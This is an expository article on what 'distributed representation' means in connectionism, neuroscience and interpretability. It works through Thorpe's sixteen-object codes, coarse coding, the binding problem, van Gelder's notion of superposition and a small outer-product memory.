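# Distributed representation in neural networks: what the term means and what it commits theorists to

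## Units, activity patterns and four ways to code sixteen objects

Most later writers start from the definitions in Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many simple computing elements in a network represents each entity, and each element is involved in representing many entities. The usual contrast is local representation, which uses one element for each entity. Both ideas have a long history in neuroscience and in connectionism, the research programme that models thought with networks of neuron-like elements.

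The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports that many people see distributed representation as characteristic of connectionism and local representation as characteristic of classical cognitive science, which models thought as the manipulation of symbols. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which compares small artificial networks with the neuroscience literature, found that "distributed representation" seemed to mean different things in that literature, and that deep learning had inherited the same ambiguities.

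### Units, weights and activity patterns

A unit is one computing element of a network, artificial or biological, with a single activity level at a time. For an artificial unit the level is a number; for a neuron in the brain it might be the rate at which the cell fires. Units influence one another through connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. A typical artificial unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function such as a threshold. Activity changes with every new input, while weights change only when the network learns, usually in small steps.

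An activity pattern is the list of activity levels of a group of units at one moment. Three units at levels 1, 0 and 1 give the pattern (1, 0, 1), which is a vector, or a point in three-dimensional space. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call the space of all such vectors activation space. It has one dimension per unit. Each unit corresponds to one axis of this space, which Bau (2024) describes in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* as a vector with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Every other direction corresponds to some combination of units.

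Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. The vehicle of a road map is ink on paper, and its content is the layout of the roads. In a network, the vehicle is usually an activity pattern, and the content might be that there is a green square in view. *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code* (deCharms and Zador, 2000) makes a related distinction between a neural code, which is a system of rules and mechanisms, and a representation, which is a message that uses those rules to carry information. It defines a representation by both its content and its function, where content is the information carried, such as what a signal signifies about a sensory input.

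"Distributed" describes vehicles and how they correspond to contents. Representing a green square with forty units doesn't make the square itself distributed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder notes in the encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* that theorists usually define kinds of distribution by the structure of the correspondence between represented items and representational resources, such as units or weights. He also allows that this approach may be misguided, and that the essence of distributed representation might be some other property.

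A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as being green. An encoder is the mapping from items or features to activity patterns, and a decoder is any mapping in the opposite direction, whether the network or a researcher applies it. Bau describes a simple artificial case in which one weight matrix turns a list of features into an activity pattern and a second matrix turns the pattern back into an estimate of the features.

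A consumer is a part of the system whose behaviour depends on the activity pattern. If a robot presses a button whenever something green comes into view, the units that drive the button press are a consumer of the pattern for colour. An engineer who works out the colour from a recording of that pattern is using a decoder. The decoder is not a consumer, because the robot would press the button without it.

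A linear readout is a decoder that only takes a weighted sum of activities and may then apply a threshold. Suppose that one unit is on for green things and another for squares. A readout that gives both units a weight of 1, and switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5, detects green squares. A green square yields a sum of 2, while a green circle or a red square yields only 1. Linear readouts come up often because an ordinary unit does very nearly the same thing with its inputs, so they show what the next unit could detect in a single step.

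### The sixteen objects

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised a small example that later writers have borrowed, including Olah (2023), an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, in an informal note titled *Distributed Representations*. Sixteen objects each have one of four colours and one of four shapes, and every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Let the colours be red, green, blue and black, and the shapes circle, square, triangle and star. Thorpe described four ways to code these objects, and the table gives the patterns for three of them under each code.

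| Code, with Thorpe's name for it | Units | Green square | Green circle | Blue star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per object ("local") | 16 | 0000 0100 0000 0000 | 0000 1000 0000 0000 | 0000 0000 0001 0000 |
| One unit per colour and one per shape ("semi-local") | 8 | 0100 0100 | 0100 1000 | 0010 0001 |
| Overlapping patterns for colours and for shapes ("semi-distributed") | 6 | 110 110 | 110 101 | 011 000 |
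| An arbitrary binary number per object ("highly distributed") | 4 | 1010 | 0101 | 1011 |

In the sixteen-unit code, exactly one unit is on for each object. The patterns for any two objects therefore differ in two units, so a green square's pattern is no closer to a green circle's than to a blue star's. Olah points out that this code, though it looks wasteful, can represent any set of objects at once. A red circle and a blue square together switch on two units, and no other set of objects switches on the same two.

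The eight-unit code has four units for the colours and four for the shapes, and each object switches on one of each. The green unit therefore helps represent four objects. Similar objects also get similar patterns. A green square differs from a green circle in two units and from a blue star in four. But the code can be ambiguous when two objects appear together. A red circle with a blue square switches on the units for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square with a blue circle. Bau recounts that Hinton and his co-authors encountered this problem in 1986 with two groups of units that encode the *x* and *y* positions of a point. If there are two points, the pattern doesn't indicate which *x* belongs with which *y*.

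In the four-unit code, the objects are numbered from 0 to 15 in arbitrary order, and each object's pattern is its number in binary. In the table, the green square is number 10, the green circle number 5 and the blue star number 11. The green square's pattern differs from the green circle's in every unit but from the blue star's in only one, so the resemblance between patterns depends on the arbitrary numbering. Each unit is on for eight objects, which need not have anything in common. The numbering has to be arbitrary because, if the first two digits gave the colour and the last two the shape, each pattern would again consist of a part for colour and a part for shape.

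Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, give a familiar example of a code similar to the four-unit one. In ASCII, the binary code for letters and digits in computers, any one bit is on for many different characters. Codes this compact work badly when two items have to be represented at once. If the units for the green square and the green circle are on together, the result is 1111, which is the pattern of some other object, because all sixteen patterns are taken. One object has the pattern 0000, with no units on at all. Elhage and colleagues therefore remark that the densest codes make most sense where items never occur together.

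Thorpe's semi-distributed code lies between these two. Olah gives two of its rules, that units A and B together mean green and that units D and E together mean square. The six units and the remaining patterns in the table are an illustration that fits those rules, and Thorpe's own table may differ. Here A, B and C code for colour, with A and B on for green, A and C for red, B and C for blue, and none of the three for black. D, E and F code for shape in the same way, with D and E on for a square, D and F for a circle, E and F for a triangle, and none of the three for a star.

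Unit A is on for both green and red objects, so its activity alone does not identify the colour. The sum of A and B shows whether an object is green, because it reaches 2 only for green. The distances between patterns are the same as in the eight-unit code. The patterns for green square and green circle differ in two units, and those for green square and blue star differ in four. The six-unit code therefore keeps the resemblances among objects, but it no longer has a separate unit for each colour and each shape.

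### Counting the information

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of four equally likely colours takes two such questions, or 2 bits, and naming one of the sixteen objects takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The mutual information between two things is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

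The four codes are equal by this measure. In each, the whole pattern determines the object, so the mutual information between pattern and object is 4 bits, and between pattern and colour 2 bits. How much a single unit carries about colour depends on the code. In the eight-unit code, the green unit is on for a quarter of the objects and carries about 0.81 bits about colour. In the four-unit code, a unit carries no information about colour if the numbering switches it on for exactly two of the four objects of every colour.

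*Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) gives an even smaller example, in which two cells store two independent yes-or-no facts. The first cell is on when exactly one of the facts holds, and the second cell records the second fact. If each fact is as likely to hold as not, neither cell alone gives any information about the first fact, but the two together determine it. The paper also states the general proposition that recoding the complete states of a system one-to-one preserves every answer the states provide. Thorpe's codes are one-to-one recodings of each other as long as only one object is present, so the amount of information in the whole pattern cannot be what makes one code distributed and another local.

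### Three codes with one name

Writers have called three of these codes "distributed", all but the sixteen-unit one. Thorpe's labels suggest a scale, and the number of units falls steadily from sixteen to four. Spratling and Johnson give a reason not to place codes on that scale by counting how many units are on at once. If a network has one unit per letter of the alphabet, showing it one letter turns on one unit, and the code counts as local. Showing it two letters turns on two units, so by the same count the code has become distributed, although the network has not changed.

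They prefer to apply the terms to the representation of a particular stimulus, and they note that a network can represent a whole stimulus in a distributed way while representing part of it locally. The eight-unit code does this, since it has a unit for green but none for the green square. It therefore satisfies the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's definition, quoted by LibreTexts, that "there is no one unit devoted to coding a given word, object, or person", but it fails a parallel definition for colours.

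Adding a fifth colour shows that the eight-unit and four-unit codes differ in kind, not just in degree. In the eight-unit code, one new unit for yellow provides patterns for four new objects, because the existing shape units also apply to yellow objects. The four-unit code has no free patterns left. A fifth unit would add sixteen, but each yellow object would need its own arbitrary pattern, and the existing assignments would not help in choosing it. Olah therefore treats the two codes as different strategies, composition and superposition, and the semi-distributed code as a mixture of both.

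If activities can take values between 0 and 1, or below 0, a code can be distributed in yet another way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a code that gives each of two features its own unit and is then rotated by 45 degrees in activation space. Both units now respond to both features, but the two feature directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Olah sets this sense of "distributed" aside as trivial because the rotation does not change the code's geometry.

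Definitions of distributed representation in the literature start from different rows of the table. In machine learning, according to Olah, the term often refers to codes like the eight-unit one. His example is word embeddings, which are vectors for words in which separate directions represent properties such as gender or plural. Under the connectionist definition of 1986, a pattern over several units represents each item and each unit helps represent many items, which fits the six-unit and four-unit codes best. Van Gelder's philosophical account takes up the second half of that definition, the sharing of the same units or weights among many contents. Neuroscientists who study population codes, in which many noisy neurons jointly encode a quantity such as a direction of movement, work with something like a graded version of the six-unit code.

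Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of an artificial network represent, have focused on layers that represent more features than they have dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls this superposition and classes it as a subtype of distributed representation. Defenders of local codes start with the sixteen-unit code, but they can also count the eight-unit code as local, because each of its units has its own plain meaning.

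## Distribution as a pattern of activity over many units

The 1986 definition by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart requires that many units represent each entity and that each unit help represent many entities. Each requirement rules out cases that the other allows. Forty units that all switch on for a green square and for nothing else would meet the first requirement, but thirty-nine of them would be redundant. A single unit that switches on for both green squares and blue stars would meet the second, but its activity would not distinguish the squares from the stars.

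Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* restates the definition as a many-to-many relationship between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons. He compares calling something distributed to calling an object "moving", presumably because both descriptions need a point of reference. Thorpe's eight-unit code fits the comparison because it is distributed for objects but not for colours.

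Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart admit that local codes are easier to understand and to build. They argue for distributed codes because these codes use networks of simple units efficiently and automatically provide several useful abilities.

### Memory and generalisation

In the 1986 chapter, each active unit stands for a "microfeature" of an item, and each weight stands for a plausible "microinference" from one microfeature to another. A positive weight between two units means roughly that if one microfeature is present, the other probably is too. Any activity pattern agrees with some of these inferences and violates others. A pattern is stable if it violates them less than the neighbouring patterns do, and the network tends to settle into stable patterns.

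This gives the network a content-addressable memory, which finds an item from part of its description. People can quickly think of an intelligent actor who is also a politician, even if part of that description is wrong. A conventional computer keeps each item at an address, which it can work out from a partial description only if the description has no errors and is of a kind the programmer foresaw. If any cue might be wrong, the computer can't rule out an item because of one mismatch, so it has to search for the best fit. In the network, the partial description switches on some of the units, these influence the others through the weights, and the activity is meant to settle into the stable pattern that fits best. This process is easy to imagine but harder to make work.

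A pattern exists in the network only while it is active. The weights can recreate it, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so no memory has its own location. There is also no sharp line between remembering and making something up. A genuine memory is a pattern that became stable because the weights changed when the event occurred, whereas a confabulation became stable as a by-product of storing several other patterns. The two may feel the same to the person remembering. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart count this in the theory's favour, since human recall also seems to be partly reconstruction. They regard such similarities between the strengths and weaknesses of distributed codes and those of people as the best psychological evidence for distributed representation.

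To store a new item without wiping out old ones, the network changes a very large number of weights by a very small amount. The changes all help the new pattern, so their effects on it add up. Their effects on an unrelated pattern mostly cancel out. Their effects on a similar pattern do not, so what the network learns about one item carries over to similar ones. For example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network makes this generalization automatically if chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, because the weights that now lead from the chimpanzee pattern to onions also lead there from most of the gorilla pattern.

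A small calculation, which is not in the chapter, shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each ape's pattern has six active units and that any two apes share four of them, three that are active for every ape and one more. A linear readout, whose weights all start at 0, is trained to output 1 for animals that like onions and 0 for animals that don't. Learning that chimpanzees like onions raises the weights of their six active units by one sixth each. This raises the readout for gorillas to 4/6, or about 0.67, although the network has been taught nothing about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, and small corrections continue until the readout is correct for all three known apes, the gorilla value falls to about 0.29. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions too, it would have risen to about 0.86.

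The drop to 0.29 depends on the three units that all the apes share. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart point out that part of each ape's pattern has to be identical, not just similar, so that this part represents the type and the rest distinguishes one species from another. The corrections then move the knowledge about onions from the shared part to the part specific to chimpanzees. Any subset of microfeatures can define a type in this way, so an animal can be both an ape and, through a different but overlapping subset, a pet.

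Generalisation and interference are the same process. If the task is to remember unrelated facts accurately, any transfer from one pattern to another is an error. Patterns at right angles to each other in activation space would prevent all interference and all generalisation.

Adding a concept is harder in a network with one unit per concept than in a distributed one. The network must at some point register the concept as new and then find a spare unit with suitable connections. If each of a million units connects at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a given set is one in a million. A distributed code needs no new unit. Slight changes to many weights can make a new pattern stable, or can gradually split one pattern into two variants. The best pattern for a new concept is one that already has roughly the right effects, because a random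 pattern would require large weight changes that would disrupt existing knowledge.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network has to represent the position of a dot in a square using 400 on-off units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart measure a code's accuracy by the number of different activity patterns that appear as the dot moves a standard distance. One option is to give 200 units to narrow intervals of *x* and 200 to narrow intervals of *y*. A dot then switches on one unit in each group, and a dot that crosses the square from side to side produces 200 different patterns.

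This code is ambiguous for two dots, just as the eight-unit code is for two objects. Dots at (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) switch on the same four units as dots at (*x*₁, *y*₂) and (*x*₂, *y*₁). This ambiguity is called the binding problem.

The problem also has a form that needs only one dot at a time. Suppose that a response unit should switch on for (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), but not for (*x*₁, *y*₂) or (*x*₂, *y*₁). Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the weights from the two *x* units, *b*₁ and *b*₂ the weights from the two *y* units, and *t* the threshold. The unit must satisfy four conditions:

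- *a*₁ + *b*₁ > *t*
- *a*₂ + *b*₂ > *t*
- *a*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ *t*
- *a*₂ + *b*₁ ≤ *t*

The first two lines together require *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ to be greater than 2*t*, while the last two require the same sum to be at most 2*t*. No choice of weights satisfies both, so a single linear readout cannot make the distinction, even though the four dots have four different patterns.

A conventional computer avoids the problem by storing the two coordinates of each dot next to each other in memory. A network can solve it directly with conjunctive coding, in which a unit responds to a combination of values. For example, each of the 400 units could respond to dots in one cell of a 20-by-20 grid. This local code works for any number of dots in different cells, but a dot that crosses the square now produces only 20 patterns. Accuracy grows with the square root of the number of units in two dimensions,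 and with the *k*th root in *k* dimensions. Distinguishing ten values along each of six dimensions would take a million units.

The grid also uses its units inefficiently. An on-off unit carries 1 bit on average if it is on half the time. When a single dot is equally likely to be in any of the 400 cells, each unit carries about 0.025 bits. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart conclude that having more units on at any moment would be more efficient, unless many features are present at once.

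### Coarse coding

Their alternative is coarse coding, which replaces the small separate cells with large overlapping zones. Each of *n* units has a circular zone of radius *r*, centred at a random point in the square, and is on when a dot is inside that zone. Because each zone covers a range of *x* and a range of *y* together, two dots far apart switch on separate clusters of units, and the pattern again shows which *x* goes with which *y*.

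To find the accuracy, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart move the dot along a straight line. The pattern changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, so the number of different patterns is about twice the number of zones the line passes through. These are the zones whose centres are within *r* of the line, so their centres lie in a strip of width 2*r*. The number of centres in the strip is proportional to *n* and to *r*, so accuracy in two dimensions is proportional to *nr*.

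In three dimensions the zones are balls, and the strip becomes a cylinder of radius *r* around the line. Its length is fixed, while its cross-section is a disc with an area proportional to *r*². In *k* dimensions the cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions and a volume proportional to *r* to the power *k* − 1. The accuracy *a* is therefore given by

*a* ∝ *n* · *r*^(*k* − 1)

Doubling the radius doubles the accuracy in two dimensions and quadruples it in three. The paper's example has six dimensions, three for the position of an edge segment in space and three for its orientation and length, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. In one dimension the exponent is zero, and coarse coding doesn't help, as Hinton notes in the lecture.

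With 400 units in a square of side 1, zones of radius 0.1 give a strip with an area of 0.2, which contains about 80 centres. A dot that crosses the square produces about 160 patterns, compared with 20 for the grid. The derivation assumes that the dot rarely enters and leaves a zone without crossing another zone's edge in between, which would bring back the earlier pattern. This is reasonable because each point lies in about twelve or thirteen zones at this radius.

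Units with larger zones give a more precise code. Each active unit narrows down the position less, but more units are active, and the dot must lie where all their zones overlap. Hinton explains the gain by the amount of boundary. Each unit has one boundary between the points that switch it on and the points that don't. Dividing the space into small regions requires a lot of boundary, and a large zone has more of it than a small one. He also gives a version with regular cells. A nine-by-nine grid of fine cells takes 81 units if each cell has its own. Three overlapping arrays of cells three times as wide take about 27 units in total, and the combination of one active unit from each array identifies the fine cell.

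The formula applies to units that are reliably on or off. Later work on neurons that fire with some randomness also finds that the number of dimensions matters, but the benefit of broad tuning is smaller. In *Neuronal Tuning*, Zhang and Sejnowski (1999) derived a general rule for how accuracy depends on the width of tuning, the range of values to which a neuron responds, and found that the effect of width depends on the number of dimensions. According to *Optimal Multivariate Tuning with Neuron-Level and Population-Level Energy Constraints* (2019), widening the tuning in every dimension raises the lower bound on error when there is one dimension, leaves it unchanged when there are two, and lowers it when there are more. Wider tuning makes the whole population fire more often, but each spike is less informative about any one dimension. In this model, broad units therefore lose the twofold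 gain that the 1986 formula gives for two dimensions, but they still have an advantage in six.

### Where coarse coding breaks down

Coarse coding works only when the features present at the same time are sparse. If many dots lie close together, each zone contains several of them, and many different arrangements produce the same pattern. Hinton describes this as gaining accuracy by giving up resolution. Accuracy is how little a point can move before the pattern changes, and resolution is how close two points can be and still be told apart. The 1986 chapter's rule of thumb is that a zone's diameter should be about the same as the spacing between features that occur together. Units that count the dots in their zones can tolerate a few close neighbours. If the features are so dense that units in a local code would already be on half the time, larger zones can only make the code worse.

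The other main limit comes from how the rest of the network uses the pattern. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart assume that the effect of a pattern is the sum of the effects of its active units. Nearby points activate nearly the same units, so they have similar effects. Coarse coding is therefore useful only if the effect a feature needs to have is roughly the average of those its neighbours need to have. They think this nearly always holds for spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. A network could first convert the coarse pattern into activity in finely tuned units, but that would cancel the saving from coarse coding. They also note, as a topic for further research, that patterns tend to become coarser when they interact, and that units may have to inhibit their neighbours to prevent this.

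Given these limits, the 1986 argument shows only that broad units are efficient for a few well-separated features in a space with several dimensions, if similar features call for similar responses. Words are a harder case for distributed codes, because words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings.

### Two words and six non-words

When items don't lie in a continuous space, each unit responds to a set of items instead of a zone, and the active units together pick out the item that belongs to all their sets. The sets must be chosen carefully, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart show with a tiny language of three-letter strings made of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *r*. Of the eight strings, only *wig* and *leg* are words, so the crossed strings *weg* and *lig* are not. A single decision unit, which acts as a linear readout, should switch on for the words and stay off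 for the other strings.

In the scheme that fails, each letter in each position has its own unit. Each of the eight strings has a different pattern over these units, and the code is distributed, since three units represent each string and each unit helps represent four strings. But the decision unit can only add up the separate contributions of the letters. A quarter of all the strings are words, and for each of the letters *w*, *l*, *i* and *e*, a quarter of the strings containing it are words. Only the last letter is informative, and it doesn't separate *wig* from *weg*. The obstacle is the same as with the dots. The total inputs for *wig* and *leg* add up to the same amount as those for *weg* and *lig*, so *wig* and *leg* cannot both be above the threshold while *weg* and *lig* are both at or below it.

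The scheme that works has one unit for the pair *wi*, one for *le* and one for *g*. If all three have a weight of 1 and the decision unit has a threshold of 1.5, *wig* and *leg* each yield a total of 2 and switch the decision unit on. The strings *weg*, *lig*, *wir* and *ler* yield 1, and *wer* and *lir* yield 0, so all six leave it off. The code is still distributed, because two units represent each word, the *wi* unit also responds to *wir*, and the *g* unit responds to four strings. This kind of code is called a conjunctive distributed representation.

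A unit for each whole word would also have worked, as they acknowledge, and in a language this small it would have taken two units instead of three. The example therefore shows that a network can solve the problem without whole-word units, but not that this saves units. It also shows that giving every item a distinct pattern isn't enough to make a distributed code usable. The letter units contain all the necessary information, but a linear readout can't extract the answer from them, so whether a code works depends partly on the decoder. They add that it's generally hard to specify beforehand which combinations a network will need, so it's better to have a learning procedure find them.

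### Arbitrary pairings and damage

If distributed codes work by giving similar items similar effects, they should be worst at arbitrary pairings, such as that of a word's spelling with its meaning. A separate unit for each word seems ideal here, because *cat* and *cot* can then have entirely separate effects. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart chose the case for that reason. Their network has three layers. Letter units feed a middle layer, which feeds units for elements of meaning, called sememes. Each middle unit responds to a set of words, such as all those that start with a certain letter, and sends input to every sememe that belongs to any word in the set. A sememe switches on only if all the active middle units send it input.

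All the sememes of the correct word then switch on, and the danger is that others do so by chance. Let each word switch on *u* middle units, let each middle unit respond to *w* words, and let *p* be the proportion of words whose meaning includes a particular sememe. A middle unit sends no input to an unwanted sememe if none of the other *w* − 1 words in its set has that sememe, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1). The sememe switches on wrongly only if every one of the *u* active units sends it input, so the probability of an error is

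*f* = [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1)]^*u*

With ten active units, sets of twenty words and a sememe that one word in a hundred has, *f* is about 0.000000025. The network has *w*/*u* = 2 words for every middle unit, so it makes almost no mistakes with half as many units as a layer of word units would need. With a sememe that one word in five has, *f* is about 0.86 and the scheme is useless. The efficiency of the shared middle layer depends on sparse meanings, much as coarse coding depends on sparse features.

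Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart also trained a small network to produce random meanings for twenty words. It had twenty middle units, as many as a local code would need, so the simulation is evidence about how such a network behaves, not about whether it saves units. After long training it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable, whereas in a layer with one unit per word it would have wiped out one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. This happens because connections among the sememes pull a damaged pattern towards the nearest familiar one. The researchers compare these errors to deep dyslexia, a condition after brain damage in which someone who sees the word "peach" may say "apricot".

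In another test they added random noise to every connection of the middle units, which reduced performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure is lower because they made the network respond faster.) Retraining restored performance much more quickly than the original learning had. Performance also improved considerably on words they left out of the retraining, although the pairings were random and the words had nothing in common. Every weight helps to store every word, so retraining on some words also removes noise for the others. A network with separate word units would not recover in this way, and they call the effect a "qualitative signature" of distributed representation. It is the chapter's most direct evidence for the second clause of the definition, since it depends on different words sharing the same weights.

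### What the definition commits its authors to

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart prefer to see distributed representations as one way to implement, in parallel hardware, schemes such as semantic networks, which store knowledge as links between concepts, and production systems, which store it as if-then rules. They say it would be wrong to treat distributed representations as an alternative to such schemes. They add, however, that a distributed implementation brings abilities such as content-addressable memory and automatic generalisation, which a more abstract theory may treat as basic operations that need no further explanation.

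"Implement" has a weaker meaning here than in computing. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *PDP Models and General Issues in Cognitive Science*, a companion chapter in the same book, reject the comparison with a high-level program and the machine instructions compiled from it. The two correspond exactly only because one was derived from the other, and Rumelhart and McClelland see no reason to think that the brain's "program" began at the higher level. They prefer the comparison with Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory, where the older theory is a useful approximation that fails in some situations. On this view, rules and schemas (mental outlines of familiar situations) approximately describe what a distributed network does.

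The definition is also compatible with the evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs. A network still needs separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures. Distribution applies within each module, so two different images are alternative patterns over the same units. "Distributed Representations" describes this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Its example of chimpanzees liking onions also needs separate modules, because the network would have difficulty representing both at once if their patterns occupied the same units. One module therefore represents who does the liking, and another represents what they like. Each module can hold a pattern for any item, so only the role has a fixed location.

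Their last concession makes the boundary with local codes less sharp than the definition suggests. A network with one unit per concept can generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas if activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar concepts. Thinking of a chimpanzee then activates many units, as it does in a distributed network, and Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart accept that the two are hard to distinguish cleanly. They think the distinction almost disappears in an earlier model of McClelland's, in which units for individual examples jointly produce a pattern over feature units. The main difference they find is that a local network keeps one unit per concept as a "handle", which makes it easy to attach a name to the concept and easy for the theorist to know what the parts of the network stand for. They warn that this understanding can be an illusion if the network's behaviour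 depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

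## Distribution as many contents held in the same resources

Retraining on some words restored others in the 1986 network because every weight helped to store every word. Van Gelder makes this kind of sharing the essence of distribution. He began in his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), from the observation that researchers claimed to have found distributed representations in many places and described them in just as many ways. In a later survey, *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (van Gelder, 1991), he quotes the connectionist Feldman, who had concluded that the term "has lost its usefulness". (PDP stands for "parallel distributed processing", another name for connectionism.)

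Van Gelder wanted to know whether an alternative to the computational theory of mind, which rests on symbolic representation, could rest on another form of representation that was equally general. His definition of distributed representation therefore had to cover the usual examples from brains, networks and holograms while excluding symbols. A definition can be adequate for describing a network and still fail to do both.

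### Extended representations and coarse codes

Van Gelder starts with the idea that a representation is distributed if it takes up many units, and he calls such representations extended. "Many" needs a benchmark. In a connectionist network the benchmark is one unit per item, and in the brain it is presumably one neuron. A hologram has no obvious benchmark, because a photographic plate isn't divided into units.

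Extended representations can be robust. In the brain, many neurons with slightly different tuning respond to the same object, so losing one makes almost no difference. But using more units does not guarantee robustness. A computer could represent the number nine as 1001 or as a string of nine 1s, and the longer string is no safer, because losing a digit turns nine into eight. A representation is robust only if no single unit is crucial and it is large compared with the damage it is likely to suffer.

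Each item must also have its own pattern over the units. The patterns may be random, or their structure may reflect the items. In one well-known network, units stand for things such as a sofa, a stove or a television, and each kind of room is a pattern over them. Many connectionists took distinctive patterns to be the essence of distribution, but van Gelder points out that a pocket calculator has them too. It encodes each number as a pattern of bits in a register, and each bit helps encode many numbers. The calculator therefore satisfies the definition that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave in 1986, although nobody would call its representations distributed in an interesting sense. He also finds their definition too narrow, because it covers only patterns of activity, not patterns of connection weights.

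The psychologist Michael Dawson reviews van Gelder's argument in *Mind Body World* (2013). The counterexample to extendedness is the mental image, which classical cognitive science has long accepted as a representation. Defenders of mental imagery hold that an image is spread over an area of cortex whose layout mirrors the space it depicts. On this view the image is extended, but it would be odd to call it distributed in the connectionist sense.

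Coarse coding, van Gelder's next candidate, adds broad, overlapping tuning to extendedness. Dawson objects that classical theories also use overlapping sets to narrow down an answer. Some classical theories of reasoning use Venn diagrams, which locate an item in the intersection of several large regions, much as a coarse code locates a dot in the overlap of several zones. So neither extendedness nor coarse coding distinguishes connectionist representations from classical ones, though this doesn't make either less useful in a network.

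### Superposition

Van Gelder's stronger notion is superposition. Two contents are superposed if the same resources, such as a group of units or a set of weights, represent both. This shared-resource superposition differs from the interpretability sense of the word, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

The definition leaves it unclear whether the contents must share the resources at the same time. A calculator's register uses the same bits for 5 and for 9, but never for both at once. If sharing over time were enough, the calculator would count as distributed again. On van Gelder's stricter thesis, a distributed scheme produces a single point in the space of possible representations that represents many contents simultaneously. On this reading, a network's weights are the clearest case, because they store everything the network has learned even while it processes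 one input. An activity pattern for a single word qualifies only if it has several contents at that moment.

### Two pairs in eight weights

A small memory shows how weights can do this. It has four input units, two output units and a weight for each of the eight connections between them. It has to store two pairs:

- input **x**₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 with output **y**₁ = (4, 2)
- input **x**₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 with output **y**₂ = (2, 6)

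To store a pair, the memory multiplies each output value by each input value and adds the product to the weight between those two units. These products form a matrix, the outer product of the two vectors, written **yx**ᵀ. After two pairs are stored, the weight matrix is *W* = **y**₁**x**₁ᵀ + **y**₂**x**₂ᵀ.

| Weights from the four input units | First pair | Second pair | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
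| To output unit 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| To output unit 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 4, 4, −2, −2 |

To recall an output, each output unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs. For **x**₁, the first output unit computes (3 + 3 + 1 + 1)/2 = 4 and the second computes (4 + 4 − 2 − 2)/2 = 2, which is exactly **y**₁. For **x**₂ the same weights give (2, 6). In general, the response to an input **x** is

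*W***x** = (**x**₁ · **x**) **y**₁ + (**x**₂ · **x**) **y**₂

where the dot product **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each input here has a dot product of 1 with itself, and the dot product of **x**₁ and **x**₂ is 0, so they are orthogonal (at right angles) and each recalls only its own output.

If the second input is changed to (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 and its output stays the same, the dot product of the two inputs is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½. **x**₁ then recalls its own output plus half of the second, **y**₁ + ½**y**₂ = (5, 5), instead of (4, 2).

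Activity patterns can be superposed in the same way. Adding the original **x**₁ and **x**₂ gives the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0). Its dot product with each of them is 1, and its dot product with a third orthogonal pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, is 0, so a decoder can detect that the first two are present and the third is not. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyses models that represent a whole set or sequence of symbols by one vector. With many dimensions, a decoder can retrieve each symbol from a large set, but interference among the symbols, called crosstalk, limits the accuracy and the amount of information that the vector can carry.

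### Learning with superposed weights

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) presented the best-known model of this kind of memory in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* to explain how people remember both particular events and general categories. Each experience changes the model's weights, and these changes combine at storage, so the memory contains only a composite. Some rival theories instead keep a separate trace of each experience and combine the traces at retrieval.

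Their smallest demonstration uses eight units, each connected to all the others, with all weights starting at 0. They presented one pattern of positive and negative inputs ten times, then a second, orthogonal pattern ten times. The final weights were the sum of the weights each pattern would have produced alone, and learning the second did not weaken the response to the first. For these patterns, the two contributions reinforce each other on 24 of the 56 connections and cancel out on the other 32. A connection can therefore have a weight of 0 in the composite even though both patterns affected it.

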